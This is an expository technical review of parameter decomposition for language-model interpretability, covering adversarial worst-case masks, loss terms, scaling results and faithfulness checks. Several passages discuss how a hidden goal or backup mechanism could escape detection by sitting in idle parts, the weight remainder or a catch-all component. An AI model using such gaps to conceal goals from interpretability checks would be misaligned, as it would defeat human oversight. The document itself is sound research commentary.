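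The objection holds for matrices with only linear steps around them. For example, suppose a 2-by-2 identity matrix passes on the three directions at 120 degrees from before. Three subcomponents that each read and write one direction add up to 1.5 times the identity matrix, so each has to shrink to two thirds of its size. On the first feature, the first subcomponent supplies two thirds of the output and the other two together supply the remaining third. Computing the output therefore takes all three subcomponents, which is worse than the two that any ordinary split would use.

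One of the paper's authors replied that networks aren't linear, and that the operations after a matrix can make the split possible. In the second half of the superposition model, for example, the matrix reads the hidden activation along each of the three directions, and the ReLU that follows zeroes the negative readings of the two absent features, as before. Scaling the subcomponents for those features by anything from 0 to 1 leaves their readings at or below zero, so the output doesn't change and their importance is 0. Each feature gets its own subcomponent, even though the directions overlap and the matrix has rank two. Without the ReLU, the same scaling would change the output.

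This refutes the claim that superposition by itself makes a split impossible. It doesn't refute the reader's exact limit, because three subcomponents are no more than the larger dimension of a 3-by-2 matrix. The author conceded that none of the toy models exceeds that limit. They reported finding far more live subcomponents than the limit allows in a matrix from a tiny language model, but called the result very preliminary. The author also agreed that the 50-neuron network was a weaker test than they had hoped, because later work suggests that it doesn't really compute in superposition.

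The author expects that networks often use an MLP's output matrix as one map for everything, because reading out each result separately would add a lot of noise, and that a decomposition should then report one map. The reader disagreed, and thought this left out the interesting part. A single map seems right as a description of the computation, because if the network applies the same map to every input, there are no separate steps to find.

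But an analyst can't learn which concepts pass through a block from the fact that it is always on. To find a hidden goal, the analyst would have to search the matrices that feed the neurons.

### Whether mechanisms add up

A deeper objection is that mechanisms may not add together at all. The method assumes that the weights are a sum of parts and that each part still works when the inactive ones are removed. Braun and colleagues call this parameter linearity, and say that whether it holds outside toy networks is an empirical question.

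This kind of decomposition could fail wherever many mechanisms share a neuron. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(total − 0.9). On some input, one mechanism contributes 0.8 to the total, and ten others, irrelevant to this input, contribute 0.02 each because their directions overlap slightly with the active one. The total is 1.0, so the neuron outputs 0.1. Without one of the ten, it still outputs 0.08, but without all ten, the total is 0.8 and it outputs 0. The eleven parts add up to the weights exactly, but no small set of them reproduces the neuron's output, because the network has come to depend on the overlap.

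A network might also have separable mechanisms that don't combine by addition. For every set of mechanisms, there could be a setting of the weights that runs only that set but can't be reached by subtracting the other mechanisms. A method that looks for a sum would then miss this structure.

Braun and colleagues, however, point to theoretical constructions that pack many small circuits into one network. The circuits' weights do add up in these constructions, and removing idle circuits changes the output only by a small amount of noise. But people designed those networks, and nobody has shown that training produces similar ones. The evidence from toy models is also weak. In the superposition model, each column of W belongs to one feature, so the weights divide without conflict. The 50-neuron network is a better test because its neurons are shared and it still worked when idle components were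 randomly removed, but it may not compute in superposition.

The objection therefore remains an open question for trained language models. If the assumption fails badly on the training text, random removal should damage the output, and training would have to keep many subcomponents active or leave a large output error. A decomposition with few active subcomponents and a small error under removal is some evidence that the assumption holds for that text, but not evidence about weights the text never uses, because removing those wouldn't change the output on that text, whatever they do on other text.

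Even if the parts add up to the original weights, there may be more than one good way to split those weights. Sharkey told Filan he was undecided about whether a trained network has a true decomposition or only a shortest description that people happen to prefer. If it has only a shortest description, then finding no part for a mechanism shows only that this description doesn't list the mechanism separately. The mechanism may still operate inside a larger part.

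## Training against worst-case ablations

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, released in May 2026 by a team led by researchers at the company Goodfire, extends the stochastic method into what the team calls adversarial parameter decomposition. The new method keeps the rank-one subcomponents and predicted causal importances, but training also tests them by searching for the masks that do the most damage.

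### Why random masks miss the worst case

In the earlier example, a single weight of 1 was split into parts of 1, +2 and −2, the last two spurious. Random masks on the spurious parts give an average squared error of 0.67. The worst masks, which keep one spurious part and remove the other, give a squared error of 4, six times the average. With 50 such pairs feeding the same output, the average squared error is 33 and the worst is 10,000, about 300 times the average. The gap grows with the number of spurious parts because their errors mostly cancel under random masks, while the worst masks give them all the same sign.

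In the team's main run, about 9,800 live subcomponents were idle at a typical token position. If each has an importance of 0, its random mask averages 0.5, and the mean of all 9,800 masks is almost always between 0.49 and 0.51. Training on random masks therefore practically never tests removing nearly all the idle subcomponents at once.

A control run without the search, but otherwise identical, failed in this region. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares the two decompositions across values of r, the random number in the mask formula. The run with the search had lower cross-entropy, especially at small r, where the idle subcomponents are almost entirely absent. This is only one pair of runs on one model, but the result agrees with the arithmetic.

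### Searching for the worst masks

The masks have the same form as before, m = g + (1 − g) × r, where g is the causal importance. The team calls r the source. The stochastic method draws the sources at random, and the new loss takes the worst ones:

worst-case loss = maximum over r of the average KL( original output, output with masks m )

During training, one optimisation therefore adjusts the sources to raise the KL divergence, while another adjusts the subcomponents and the importance function to lower it. The first optimisation cannot ablate a subcomponent with an importance of 1, because its mask is 1 whatever the source is.

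The search uses gradient ascent. In the one-weight example, the squared error is 4(r₁ − r₂)². Starting from r₁ = 0.6 and r₂ = 0.5, the error is 0.04, and its slopes with respect to r₁ and r₂ are 0.8 and −0.8. A step of 0.25 times the slope moves the sources to 0.8 and 0.3, and the error rises to 1. The slopes are now 4 and −4, so the next step would give 1.8 and −0.7. Sources have to stay between 0 and 1, so the code clamps these values to 1 and 0, and the error reaches its maximum of 4.

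In a real model, each ascent step takes a forward and a backward pass, and a search from scratch would need many steps for every batch. The training code instead keeps the sources from one batch to the next and updates them three times per batch. Every subcomponent has its own source at each of the 512 positions in each of the batch's 64 sequences, which comes to about 1.3 billion numbers. Because the sources carry over while the text changes with every batch, the search tends to settle on masks that do damage on many texts.

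A search that carries over from batch to batch can also get stuck. The subcomponents might adapt to the current sources and leave them at a local peak, so that the training loss is low even though far worse masks exist. For evaluation, the team therefore starts a new search on each batch, runs it for more steps, and uses one set of sources for all the sequences in the batch. At the end of the main run, the persistent search found a divergence of 0.57 nats and a fresh one found 0.93. Part of this difference may arise because the training loss masks only a random selection of the matrices at a time, which is an easier test.

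Training also keeps a loss on random masks, with the same weight as the worst-case loss. Without the random-mask loss, optimisation can stall early, or focus so much on worst cases that results on ordinary ones get worse.

The importance function has also changed from a tiny network for each subcomponent to one transformer that takes the inputs to all the matrices at once and predicts every importance. It can use the whole text, including tokens after the position in question, which the model under study can't use. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model has. The predictions of which parts an input needs therefore come from a network that is no easier to inspect than the model itself.

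### The frequency penalty and the weight remainder

A rank-one subcomponent can still contain two unrelated mechanisms. If one mechanism reads direction V₁, the other reads V₂, and both write to U, their sum is U(V₁ + V₂)ᵀ, which is also rank one. The team saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent had one role when the activation along its reading direction was positive and another when it was negative.

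The importance loss gives no reason to separate the two. If each mechanism matters at 500 different positions, the combined subcomponent has an importance of 1 at 1,000 positions, and two separate ones have the same total. The new frequency penalty is

s × log₂(1 + s)

for each subcomponent, divided by the number of positions in the batch, where s is the sum of gᵖ over those positions. Before the division, the combined subcomponent has a penalty of 9,967 and the two separate ones have a total of 8,969, so training now favours the split. Cutting a single mechanism into two weaker copies would still double the penalty, as it does with the importance loss.

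The team justifies the logarithm by arguing that a part in frequent use has to be specified more precisely, but they chose it largely by trial and aren't confident that it is the best form. Because s is a count over the batch, doubling the batch size adds about 1 to the logarithm and slightly strengthens the pressure for sparsity. Changing the batch size may therefore require retuning.

The weight remainder makes the parts add up exactly. For each matrix it is

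Δ = W − (U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …)

The earlier method only penalised this difference, whereas the new one treats it as an extra part with a fixed importance of 0. Random masks and the search can both scale it down or remove it, so training discourages it from holding anything the output needs. Unlike a subcomponent, though, the remainder can have any rank and could contain something complicated. The loss therefore also penalises its size:

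loss = 0.5 × worst-case loss + 0.5 × random-mask loss + 0.0002 × importance loss + 0.0001 × frequency loss + 10⁷ × remainder loss

The remainder loss is the average squared entry of Δ. The exponent p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training, because a large exponent is easier to optimise and a small one comes closer to counting the subcomponents in use.

These are the values at the final training step of the main run:

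| Term | Value | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss | 0.573 | 0.29 |
| Random-mask loss | 0.242 | 0.12 |
| Importance and frequency losses | 1,102 (combined) | 0.22 |
| Remainder loss | 0.0000024 | 24.0 |

The remainder accounts for about 97 percent of the total, so a curve of the total loss says almost nothing about the other terms.

### The main run

The team trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed 24 matrices, four from the attention block and two from the MLP in each layer. They left out the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into activations and, in this model, also turns the final activations into predictions. That matrix holds more than half of the parameters, so "the whole model" here means the 28 million weights between input and output.

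The run started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still alive at the end. Each position used 205 of them on average, or between eight and nine per matrix, where each matrix has a rank of up to 768. The second layer had 848 live subcomponents and used 19 at a time, while the last had 3,472 and used 92. Training the decomposition took a quarter as much text as training the model, but each batch required several passes through the model.

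The next table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text when different subcomponents are present. All rows but the first leave out the weight remainder. "Compute recovered" is the point in the original model's training at which its cross-entropy equaled the decomposed model's.

| Subcomponents present | Cross-entropy | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
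| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, scaled by their importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second row shows that the remainder contributes little to ordinary predictions. But the model in that row uses every subcomponent, so it is no simpler than the original. An analyst who explains an output by the 205 subcomponents in use is relying on the fourth row, where the model predicts about as well as it did 12 percent of the way through training.

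Removing the idle subcomponents entirely also does more harm than weakening them at random (2.94 against 2.84). If they were really idle, neither should matter, so together they evidently still contribute to the network's computation.

The team compares these figures favourably with the 10 percent that Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-4, where a dictionary replaced only one layer. The comparison does support the method, but the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. A checkpoint from the middle of a run, when the learning rate is still high, usually predicts worse than a model whose training was planned to end there, so comparing against such checkpoints probably makes the decomposition look better than it is.

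### How much a longer search finds

For the worst-case test, the team ran fresh searches of different lengths on a batch of 128 sequences:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would be at most 10.8 nats from the original. At 160 steps the decomposed model is therefore much worse than uniform guessing, because it gives almost no probability to the tokens that the original model predicts. The search produces this result by changing only the remainder and the subcomponents that the importance function rates as partly or wholly unnecessary.

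At 20 steps the damage is moderate, and text generated under those masks is not complete nonsense. But 20 steps is a limit on the search, not a property of the decomposition. The team describes its search as relatively primitive, so even 40.2 nats is only a lower bound on the worst case. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says that if the subcomponents have the intended properties, "we can be confident that we've found real, computational structure". One of those properties is that the model behaves the same whatever happens to the unimportant subcomponents, and in the table this holds only against a weak search.

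### Noise from idle circuits

The team argues that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. In the theoretical constructions that pack many circuits into one network, each idle circuit adds a little noise, and the network works because the noise mostly cancels.

Suppose 400 idle circuits each add +0.01 or −0.01 to a number that should be 1. Their sum is typically about 0.01 × √400 = 0.2 in size, which the network can tolerate. But a search that removes the roughly 200 negative ones and keeps the positive ones changes the number by about 2, which breaks the output. The only way to prevent this is to mark the noisy circuits as important. The description of what the network does on this input then grows from one circuit to hundreds, even though most people would still want to say that it used one.

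On a single input, this noise looks like the spurious pairs from earlier, since both consist of contributions that cancel. But the +2 and −2 cancel in the same way on every input, so one choice of masks does damage on all of them, whereas the signs of the noise change with the input. If the search keeps the 200 circuits that were positive on one input, their sum on another is typically only about 0.14. The evaluation therefore makes the search use the same sources for a whole batch, which should let it find systematic flaws but give it little opportunity to exploit noise.

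But the figures in the table come from a search with this restriction. A single set of masks raised the average divergence over 128 sequences to 40 nats, so noise peculiar to single inputs doesn't obviously explain the result. The search could still fit some noise that the batch happens to share, because it has tens of thousands of sources to adjust. Applying the same masks to a second batch would help to settle this. If they did similar damage there, the decomposition would have a systematic flaw.

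It is also uncertain how much of this noise trained models contain. Researchers at Anthropic noticed that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens, and suggested that these connections were interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) note in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that the suggestion came without further evidence, and they train a one-layer transformer in which they can examine such connections individually.

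The team admits that it has no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. As a practical matter, it proposes judging this by which ablations people will actually perform, and on what text. A decomposition is good enough if nobody will use the harmful combinations. For example, somebody who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter on biology texts. That choice is very unlikely to match a harmful combination for a text about cooking, and if it did, the edited model would misbehave on that one text.

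The practical standard is reasonable for editing, but it gives up part of the original aim. The team concedes that idle circuits "really are *somewhat* involved" in the output, and that a description without them is only mostly faithful. It also says it is unclear whether the present decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single inputs to add up to an account of the model. They add up only if the subcomponents that explain one input and those that explain another still work on both inputs when all of them are present. The standard is even weaker for someone looking for a hidden goal, because they can't list the relevant inputs in advance.

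### Tuning a run

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* includes a recipe for new models. It keeps the weights of the worst-case and random-mask losses at 0.5 and the schedule for p unchanged. The remaining settings are listed here roughly in the order of how much attention they need:

1. The weight of the importance loss, which is usually among the most sensitive settings.
2. The learning rate.
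3. The learning rate of the mask search, which depends on the main learning rate.
4. The weight of the frequency loss. Half the weight of the importance loss is a good start, and raising it may mean lowering the other, since both push towards sparsity.
5. The number of subcomponents, ideally no more than about twice the number that end up alive. A trial run shows where that is, because the average importances usually drop sharply between live and dead subcomponents. The main run itself had nearly four times as many as it needed.
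6. The weight of the remainder loss. Raise it tenfold at a time until the model with all subcomponents present performs almost like the original. Overshooting does little harm.

Larger models will probably also need a larger importance function, and deeper ones more search steps with a lower search learning rate.

The two numbers to watch are the divergence under a fresh search and the number of subcomponents in use. The number in use starts high and falls as p falls, so early in a run the importance loss better predicts its final value. Weighting the importance loss too heavily makes the decomposition collapse, with few subcomponents active and poor output, while weighting it too lightly leaves too many active at once. If the frequency penalty is too low, a few subcomponents end up with several unrelated roles each. If the persistent search finds a low divergence but a fresh search finds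 a high one, the persistent search has probably got stuck.

Performance with only the important subcomponents present is a useful check because the method doesn't train on it. The team says adding it to the loss would make the score almost perfect without capturing any more of the model's computation.

The team also corrects an earlier finding of its own. In the stochastic method, a high weight on the importance loss seemed to split one block into many spurious pieces. Most of the splitting disappears when the code no longer allows masks slightly below zero, so it was mostly an implementation fault.

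### Grouping subcomponents

To reassemble mechanisms that span several matrices, the team groups subcomponents after training by minimising a description length:

cost = sum over groups of (number of positions where the group is in use) × (log₂ k + α × rank)

Here k is the number of groups, and a group is in use if any of its members is. The calculation is the same as in the example with 10-bit names and 8-bit strengths, with α in place of the 8 bits. The procedure starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges one pair at a time, choosing at random among the merges that give the lowest bit counts so that an early bad merge doesn't lock in a poor result. It continues until one group is left, then returns to the point where merging stopped saving bits.

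The result depends heavily on α. With 10,000 groups and α = 1, two subcomponents that are in use equally often merge if the second is in use at least 13 percent of the time that the first is. With α = 10, the threshold is 60 percent. The team did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because subcomponents were usually interpretable by themselves.

The grouping procedure counts only subcomponents that are in use at the same position. In induction, the query part acts at the current token and the key part at an earlier one, so the procedure may never group them. Because grouping happens after training, training was also stricter than necessary. It required the output to be preserved when either half of an idle component was removed, when only removal of the whole component would matter.

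In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner tested whether joint use is the right basis for grouping. He compared ten similarity measures on 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms, scoring each grouping from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match). Joint use, weighted by the importance values, scored 0.99, while the best gradient-based measure scored 0.25. Converting the importances to yes or no first gave 0.98 with a cut-off of 0.1, but 0.76 with the original procedure's default of 0.01. The 0.76 figure has wide uncertainty, but the continuous values are the safer choice.

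Joint use isn't always informative. On 27 artificial decompositions built with known groups, it did no better than chance, and a gradient-based measure scored 0.36.

No correct grouping is known for the 67M-parameter model, so Mayner measured how well a limited number of groups preserves its output. Joint use again did best. In a test on closing brackets, removing the groups selected by joint use lowered the log-probability of the right token by 7 to 8 nats more than removing those selected by two gradient-based measures. But it also disrupted predictions on unrelated text more, by about 6 nats in one comparison, so some of the apparent advantage may come from selecting groups whose removal damages more of the model.

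### Larger models

Tests on larger models since May 2026 have been discouraging. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the adversarial method to one matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. To measure interpretability, they gave a language model four texts on which one subcomponent was in use and a fifth on which a different one was, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The last column shows how well edits hit their target, compared with removing the same number of subcomponents at random.

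| Model and matrix | Odd one out, adversarial method | Odd one out, rival method | Edit precision, adversarial / rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first MLP | 37% | 68% | 0.9 / 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, middle MLP | 20% | 62% | 0.5 / 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B, middle attention block | 22% | 57% | 0.9 / 6.7 |

On Gemma, the subcomponents also responded to many of the same tokens, which suggests a collapsed decomposition. Cao and colleagues found that the sparsity losses tended to be either too weak or too strong. Scores on the larger models stayed poor even when a subcomponent counted as in use only above an importance of 0.1.

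The comparison doesn't establish that the method can't scale. It comes from people proposing a rival method, and they used the same importance-loss weight on all three models, although the recipe lists that weight among the settings that most often need tuning. They also gave GPT-2's matrix 24,576 subcomponents, compared with 3,072 for a matrix of the same shape in the original run, and trained on 2 billion tokens instead of 13 billion. Still, a method that fails without careful tuning is hard to use on a model where each attempt is expensive.

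The rival method trains a sparse dictionary on the residual stream and uses each latent as a switch for one rank-one piece of the matrix. The pieces are trained to reproduce the matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't pass back through all the later layers. Cao and colleagues think this is why the method works better on deep models. Adding the same local loss to the adversarial method did raise its interpretability scores, but only to 25 and 24 percent on the two larger models.

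But the rival method has no loss that makes the pieces add up to the original weights and none that tests the removal of idle pieces. Cao and colleagues left both out after finding that they had mixed or negative effects. They point out that a transcoder is a special case of their approach. The rival method's pieces may be easier to read and edit, but it drops the two requirements that made parameter decomposition attractive to someone who wants to know what the weights could do on other text.

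Another way to reduce the compute needed is to decompose only part of what a model does. Vigouroux and Sharkey propose this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, because fully decomposing a large model takes vast amounts of compute. Their method finds the components that process chosen inputs, which can range from a single prompt to a large subtask, and assigns everything else to one high-rank catch-all component. They used it to extract the part of a four-layer transformer that handles CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The method suits questions about a known behaviour, but an unknown goal would most likely end up in the catch-all component.

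## Checking that a decomposition matches the original computation

A decomposition can reproduce a model's output but compute it differently. Several checks can reveal this, and it makes sense to start with those that need only a finished decomposition, before those that require training new ones or editing the model. For weight decompositions, most of the results come from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, whose authors invented the method and chose the tests. Few results come from other researchers, and those from researchers with a rival method are less favourable.

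### Changing what the replacement reads

An evaluator can check transcoders by training them in one condition and testing them in another. For a small model with four MLPs, the evaluator can replace one MLP at a time or all four together. When all four are replaced, each transcoder can receive either the activation that the original model had at that point, called a clean input, or the activation in the running replacement, which includes the errors of the earlier transcoders. An exact copy of each MLP would work in all three conditions.

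The Goodfire team did this with its 67M-parameter model and transcoders trained on KL divergence. The table shows how much the transcoders raised the model's cross-entropy, in nats:

| Training condition | Tested in the same condition | Tested in another |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 (inputs with errors) |
| Inputs with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean inputs) |
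| One MLP at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four at once) |

Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents write to several layers, showed the same pattern. The weight decomposition stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in all three conditions.

The transcoders fail the swap because they learn to compensate for one another's errors. Suppose an activation starts at 1 and each of two MLPs adds a number equal to its input, so the activation goes from 1 to 2 to 4. If the first transcoder adds only 0.5, the second receives 1.5 and must add 2.5 to reach 4, so it learns to multiply its input by 1.67. Given the clean input of 2, it adds 3.33 to the 1.5, for a total of 4.83. If it were trained on clean inputs, it would learn to multiply by 1.25, and the total when it receives 1.5 would be 3.38.

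A faithful copy of the second MLP, with a multiplier of 1, would reach only 3 or 3.5, depending on the condition, because it would not make up for the first transcoder's shortfall. Training on the final output therefore pushes the second transcoder away from the MLP it is supposed to copy.

The weight decomposition had an advantage in this test because its training masks a random selection of matrices at each step, which exposes it to many mixtures of original and replaced parts. Transcoders trained on a mixture of conditions would be a fairer comparison. In the condition they were trained on, the best transcoders did better than the weight decomposition. For example, with 16 active latents and clean inputs, they raised cross-entropy by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the weight decomposition. In a separate comparison, the weight decomposition did better than transcoders trained only to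 copy each MLP's output, under all three ways of counting active parts. It no longer did better when the transcoders were also trained on the model's output.

These comparisons mean little unless the decomposition preserves the output reasonably well, and in one outside test the adversarial method did not. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs out of the layer 8 MLP in GPT-2 small. The adversarial method improved slowly, then levelled off at a cross-entropy too high to match the other methods, so the researchers left it out of their later tests. A variant that trained on the matrix's own output did reach the required level. The researchers were promoting their own method, and a badly tuned run could produce the same result, but the result agrees with the poor scores that Cao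 and colleagues got on larger models.

If a decomposition passes the swap test, its layers are not compensating for one another. It could still split a single layer badly, for example by cutting a matrix into two random pieces that are always active together.

### Attacking the explanation of one prediction

On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the 67M-parameter model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To explain this prediction, the team froze the subcomponents and learned new importances that only had to make "her" likely at that position. One version used the importances themselves as masks, so that every unimportant subcomponent was off, and it kept 6 subcomponents. Another also had to withstand random and worst-case masks, and it kept 150. These are the probabilities of "her" under each kind of mask:

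| Subcomponents kept | All others off | Others scaled at random | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The small account, which uses six subcomponents, is plausible. Four of them carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost" through the last layer's attention block. The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Removing one of the first four from the original model changes its top answer to "his", so the account includes something the original prediction depends on. The same six subcomponents also produce "her" on "The lady lost her crown".

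But the six only have to raise the score of "her", because the test has switched off everything that favours other words. Suppose they give "her" a score of 3. Some other circuits give "the" a score of 5, and a third group lowers it to 2. If these are the only two candidates, the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.73. With only the six present, "the" has a score of 0, and the probability of "her" rises to 0.95. A search for the worst masks keeps the circuits that favour "the" and removes the ones that lower its score. "Her" then scores 3 and "the" scores 5, so the probability of "her" falls to 0.12. The circuits that lower the score of "the" are part of how the model reaches its answer, and the small account omits them.

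It is therefore a warning sign when an account gives the answer a higher probability than the model does, as here (0.895 against 0.586). It is only a warning sign because the training objective rewards any increase in the probability of "her", and the 150-part account also exceeds the model's probability when everything else is off. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds that such small accounts often do much better at a task than the model, with accuracy close to 100 percent. Pruning with random masks doesn't solve the problem either. The resulting account had 14 subcomponents, and its probability for "her" also fell below 0.0005 in the worst case.

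A second example compares the masks with a direct intervention on the model. On the prompt "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with probability 0.547. The team took a 158-part account of this prediction and tested the effect of removing its output subcomponents in one attention block (layer 1, counting from zero) at the final position. Removing them from the original model lowered the probability to 0.015. Removing them from the account lowered it to a similar 0.021 under worst-case masks, but the probability stayed at about 1 when everything unimportant was switched off. Someone using that simpler test would have concluded that the attention block wasn't needed.

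The gap between 6 and 150 is partly due to the settings, because the penalty on importance was 11 times as large for the account with 6 subcomponents. For the bracket prompt, the penalties differed only by a factor of two, but the two accounts still had 14 and 158 subcomponents, so most of the difference probably comes from the worst-case masks.

The larger accounts are also incomplete. The search for the worst masks took only four steps, yet it reduced the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443. Longer searches did far more damage to the decomposition as a whole. A similar account for "The prince lost his crown" had 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the "princess" account. As one would hope, the shared subcomponents include those that respond to the verb but not those that represent femaleness. However, the team followed only the main pathways and did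 not try to understand all 150 parts, so no one can yet read the account that survives the search from end to end.

Many common tests resemble the easy version of this one. Yan and colleagues measure sufficiency by keeping a chosen set of units and fixing the rest at their average values, and necessity by doing the reverse. Mayner measured how much of a prediction was recovered when only a chosen set of groups was on. For "her" after "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the chosen groups recovered 99.9 percent of the lost log-probability. High scores show that a set of parts can produce the answer and that the model relies on some of them. The six subcomponents meet both conditions but leave out most of the computation.

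### Retraining with other seeds

If a decomposition finds the parts that a model really uses, training it again from a different random start should find the same ones. To measure this, the Goodfire team took each part from one run, found the most similar part in another run by cosine similarity, and averaged the results. They trained five runs of each kind:

| Parts compared | Average best match |
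|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on KL | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on KL | 0.35 |
| Subcomponents, reading directions only | 0.52 |
| Subcomponents, writing directions only | 0.48 |
| Subcomponents, both directions together | 0.28 |
| Groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |

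For untrained subcomponents, the match was about 0.13 for single directions and 0.01 for both together. Trained subcomponents are therefore much more alike than chance, but much less alike than transcoders trained to copy activations. Training on outputs seems to be part of the reason, because the transcoders lost about half their consistency when trained on KL. Dictionaries trained on KL alone had the same weakness, because many different activations lead to the same output.

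Two runs can match poorly even if neither is wrong. Suppose a network uses a 2-by-2 identity matrix. One run might split it into subcomponents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both pairs add up to the identity matrix. But the reading directions match at only 0.71 between runs, and so do the writing directions. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of these two figures, so the subcomponents match at only 0.5.

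If this were the main reason for the low figures, comparing whole groups would remove most of the difference, because the groups would match even where their members didn't. But the match rose only from 0.28 to 0.32. That gives little support to the harmless explanation, though the groups are unreliable because the team hardly tuned the grouping procedure.

The team doubts that there is a single correct decomposition. Networks may train well because many different settings of the weights work equally well, and there may likewise be many equally faithful ways to decompose a network. Whether or not the team is right, if a subcomponent for a particular mechanism appears in two runs out of five, its absence from a single run is weak evidence that the network lacks that mechanism.

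Activation dictionaries also vary between seeds, even with purely local training. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two dictionaries with 131,000 latents, trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 percent of their latents. TopK dictionaries were less consistent than ReLU ones. The small transcoders above, with about 4,000 latents per dictionary, matched relatively well, but much larger ones may not.

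Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a narrower version of the check on the same 67M-parameter model. Their targeted method decomposed only what the model does on "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which it completes with "np" and "pd". The reading directions from two seeds agreed closely, but the writing directions agreed less well in the matrices that control attention, probably because queries and keys can change together and still match.

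They also compared separate decompositions of each prompt with a joint decomposition of both. The joint decomposition had 77 subcomponents, of which 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate runs. Of these, 18 matched only the numpy run, 19 only the pandas run, and 32 both. This check is useful because it doesn't require knowing the correct decomposition, and subcomponents that were artifacts of fitting a run's particular prompts would be unlikely to match across runs.

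But on the same two prompts, the full decomposition of the model uses 1,708 subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute much of the difference to merging. If two subcomponents in the same matrix are always active together in constant proportions on the target text, one rank-one part can replace both. The number of parts therefore depends heavily on the range of text, even when each run is consistent with itself, and a count from a narrow run is weak evidence of how many mechanisms the model has.

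### Retraining at other sizes

Training decompositions with different capacities tests whether they find parts of the model or just use all the capacity they are given. The Goodfire team trained weight decompositions with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents (about 19,000 to 156,000). In each, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens, and the output quality and the number active at a time stayed roughly constant. By contrast, nearly all latents stayed alive in transcoders with 4,000 latents and in those with 32,000.

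Transcoders can use extra capacity by splitting latents, but the random and worst-case masks make splitting less useful for subcomponents. If training split one mechanism into many specialised versions and marked only one as important on each input, the masks would often switch several of the others back on, and the output would be too large and point in the wrong direction.

The flat count is good evidence that extra capacity doesn't cause this kind of splitting, but the team's second piece of evidence is weaker. They counted how many parts of a small decomposition had more than one counterpart in a large one, defining counterparts as parts whose writing directions have a cosine similarity above 0.5. This was true of 57 percent of latents in the smaller per-layer transcoders but only 2.7 percent of subcomponents. However, subcomponents often have no close counterpart even in another run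 of the same size, where the average best match between writing directions was 0.48. Few of them could therefore have two counterparts, whether or not splitting had occurred.

Two runs could each find 7,000 subcomponents and still divide the model's weights quite differently, so an evaluator needs the seed comparison as well as a stable count.

### Planting a mechanism

Runs can agree even when all of them are wrong in the same way. To rule this out, an evaluator needs a network that contains a known mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues used such toy models, and Vigouroux and Sharkey repeated one of the tests with their targeted method. When they targeted three inputs of a network with 100 inputs, the method recovered exactly the three mechanisms for those inputs and learned not to activate them on the other 97.

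The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal where Anthropic researchers publish, describes a similar test for transcoders. The network computes the absolute value of each input with two neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A faithful transcoder should have two latents for each input, one for positive values and one for negative values. If it instead has many latents that each respond to a particular combination of inputs, it has not recovered the computation, even if it reproduces the outputs well.

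Vigouroux and Sharkey found a more serious problem when they also planted a mechanism with a backup. They trained a small transformer with two attention layers to copy a number from the start of a short sequence. During training they randomly dropped the contribution of one layer or the other, so each layer had to learn the task by itself, and the finished network had two mechanisms for it. Their decomposition missed many of the subcomponents involved.

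A decomposition can omit one of two mechanisms that each produce the right answer, because a probability already near 1 can't rise much. Suppose each mechanism alone adds 8 to the log-odds of the right answer. With one of them, the probability is 0.9997, and with both it is 0.9999999. Dropping the second mechanism raises the loss by only about 0.0003 nats and removes the whole penalty on its importance. Worst-case masks can't expose the omission, because the output hardly changes however far the second mechanism is turned on or off. The masks only prevent the decomposition from marking both mechanisms as unimportant.

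In a search, a decomposition can therefore pass a worst-case test and still leave a working mechanism among its idle parts or in the weight remainder. In the targeted method, the second copy ends up in the catch-all component and is effectively lost.

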